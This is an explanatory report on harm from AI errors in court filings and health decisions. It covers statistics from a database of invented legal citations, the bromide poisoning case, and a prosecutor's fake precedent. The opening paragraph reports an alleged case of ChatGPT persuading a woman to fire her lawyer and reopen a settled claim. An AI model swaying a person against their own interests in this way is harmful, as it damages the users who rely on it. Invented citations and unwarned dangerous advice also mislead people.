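One lawsuit alleges that a chatbot replaced an expert. According to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, an insurer sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had already settled. OpenAI's liability is unproven, and the insurer making the allegation had to defend the reopened claim.

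### Invented citations in court

The best-documented AI mistakes by both experts and lay users are citations of court cases that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with invented citations. It had 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on October 12 and counted the American cases.

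| Who relied on the invented material | US cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 | 59% |
| Lawyers | 587 | 39% |
| All US cases, including a few others | 1,492 | 100% |

The split has been stable. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that it was about 60% to 40% in June. Hicks reports that people representing themselves are also the majority worldwide, with lawyers involved in more than 800 cases. A researcher writing for Stanford CIS (2025) checked 117 American cases attributed to lawyers or their staff and found two that actually involved people representing themselves and one duplicate.

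Lawyers' large share is weak evidence that legal training offers little protection, because lawyers also file far more cases. Cohen-Sasson's data show nearly five federal civil cases with a lawyer for each one without. Relative to cases filed, self-represented people therefore appear in the American part of the database about seven times as often as lawyers. That ratio is probably too high, because the database also covers state courts, where many more people lack a lawyer. It also doesn't show whether self-represented people are more likely to use AI, less likely to catch its mistakes, or both.

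The database does not count AI-assisted filings without invented material, so it gives no error rate. It also leaves out most mistakes that nobody noticed. Charlotin includes cases where a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, plus some where AI use was only alleged, and says the full number of fake citations is necessarily larger. Only 116 of the 587 American entries for lawyers record a professional sanction.

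Courts may be more likely to write about a lawyer's mistake, since they can fine the lawyer or refer the matter to a regulator. In the American data, 158 of the lawyers' entries record a payment, with a median of $3,000. Bloomberg Government had earlier counted at least 24 fines for people representing themselves, the largest over $66,000. However, people without a lawyer often face an opponent who has one, and that lawyer has the means and a strong reason to check every citation.

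American cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October 12. But the number of cases worldwide fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI and told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. Some recent decisions may also not have reached the database yet.

Fewer invented cases would help lay users less than the falling count suggests, because the mistakes that remain take more expertise to catch. Hicks, who works for the non-profit Free Law Project, distinguishes four kinds:

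| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | A free online search |
| The case is real but doesn't support the point | A careful reading of the case |
| The case is real, but a court has since overturned it | A specialised database, usually paid |
| The argument gives up a point the client needed | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Someone with no legal training can now check whether a case exists, if they know to. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) cites courts that have observed that people without lawyers often don't know AI can invent cases. Almost none of them can catch the last kind of mistake. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A lawyer has a reasonable chance of noticing this, but a tenant would probably think the document looked professional.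 In the earlier formula, better AI raises *a* for both, but the lay user's *r* could fall as the obvious mistakes disappear.

### Two mistakes in detail

The best-known medical case comes from a 2025 case report by Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk. A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. Bromide is toxic when it builds up in the body. He came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and stayed for three weeks.

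The man had studied nutrition at college and could design an experiment on himself, but he didn't know enough to see the danger. His doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its suggestions included bromide. It gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Bromide can be a sensible substitute in some uses outside food, so the advice may have been right for a question the man didn't mean to ask. A professional would have asked what the substitute was for, just as one would have asked about the symptoms that participants in the British trial left out.

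A mistake by a trained user reached the High Court in London in 2026. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor relied on a precedent that did not exist. The Guardian understood that it came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Two senior judges called her explanation unsatisfactory. If the account is right, the prosecutor may never have decided to use AI for the case, and a rule about chatbots might not have stopped her. Her training enabled her to look up the precedent but apparently did not ensure that she did.

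Other professionals in England and Wales have made similar mistakes. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's search of published judgments, which found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between oil companies relied on an invented ruling. In another, a police officer asked Copilot to write a victim's statement that would "achieve the highest sentence". The officer misused the tool deliberately, so skill at spotting AI errors would not have prevented it.

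Both the bromide poisoning and the prosecutor's mistake were discovered because a trained person examined the result. Judges and opposing lawyers routinely read what each side files in court, but nobody routinely checks decisions made at home. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone to wait and they get worse, hospital staff may record the illness without learning about the chatbot. Case reports therefore probably undercount harm to lay users more than harm from professionals' mistakes, though no study has measured the difference.
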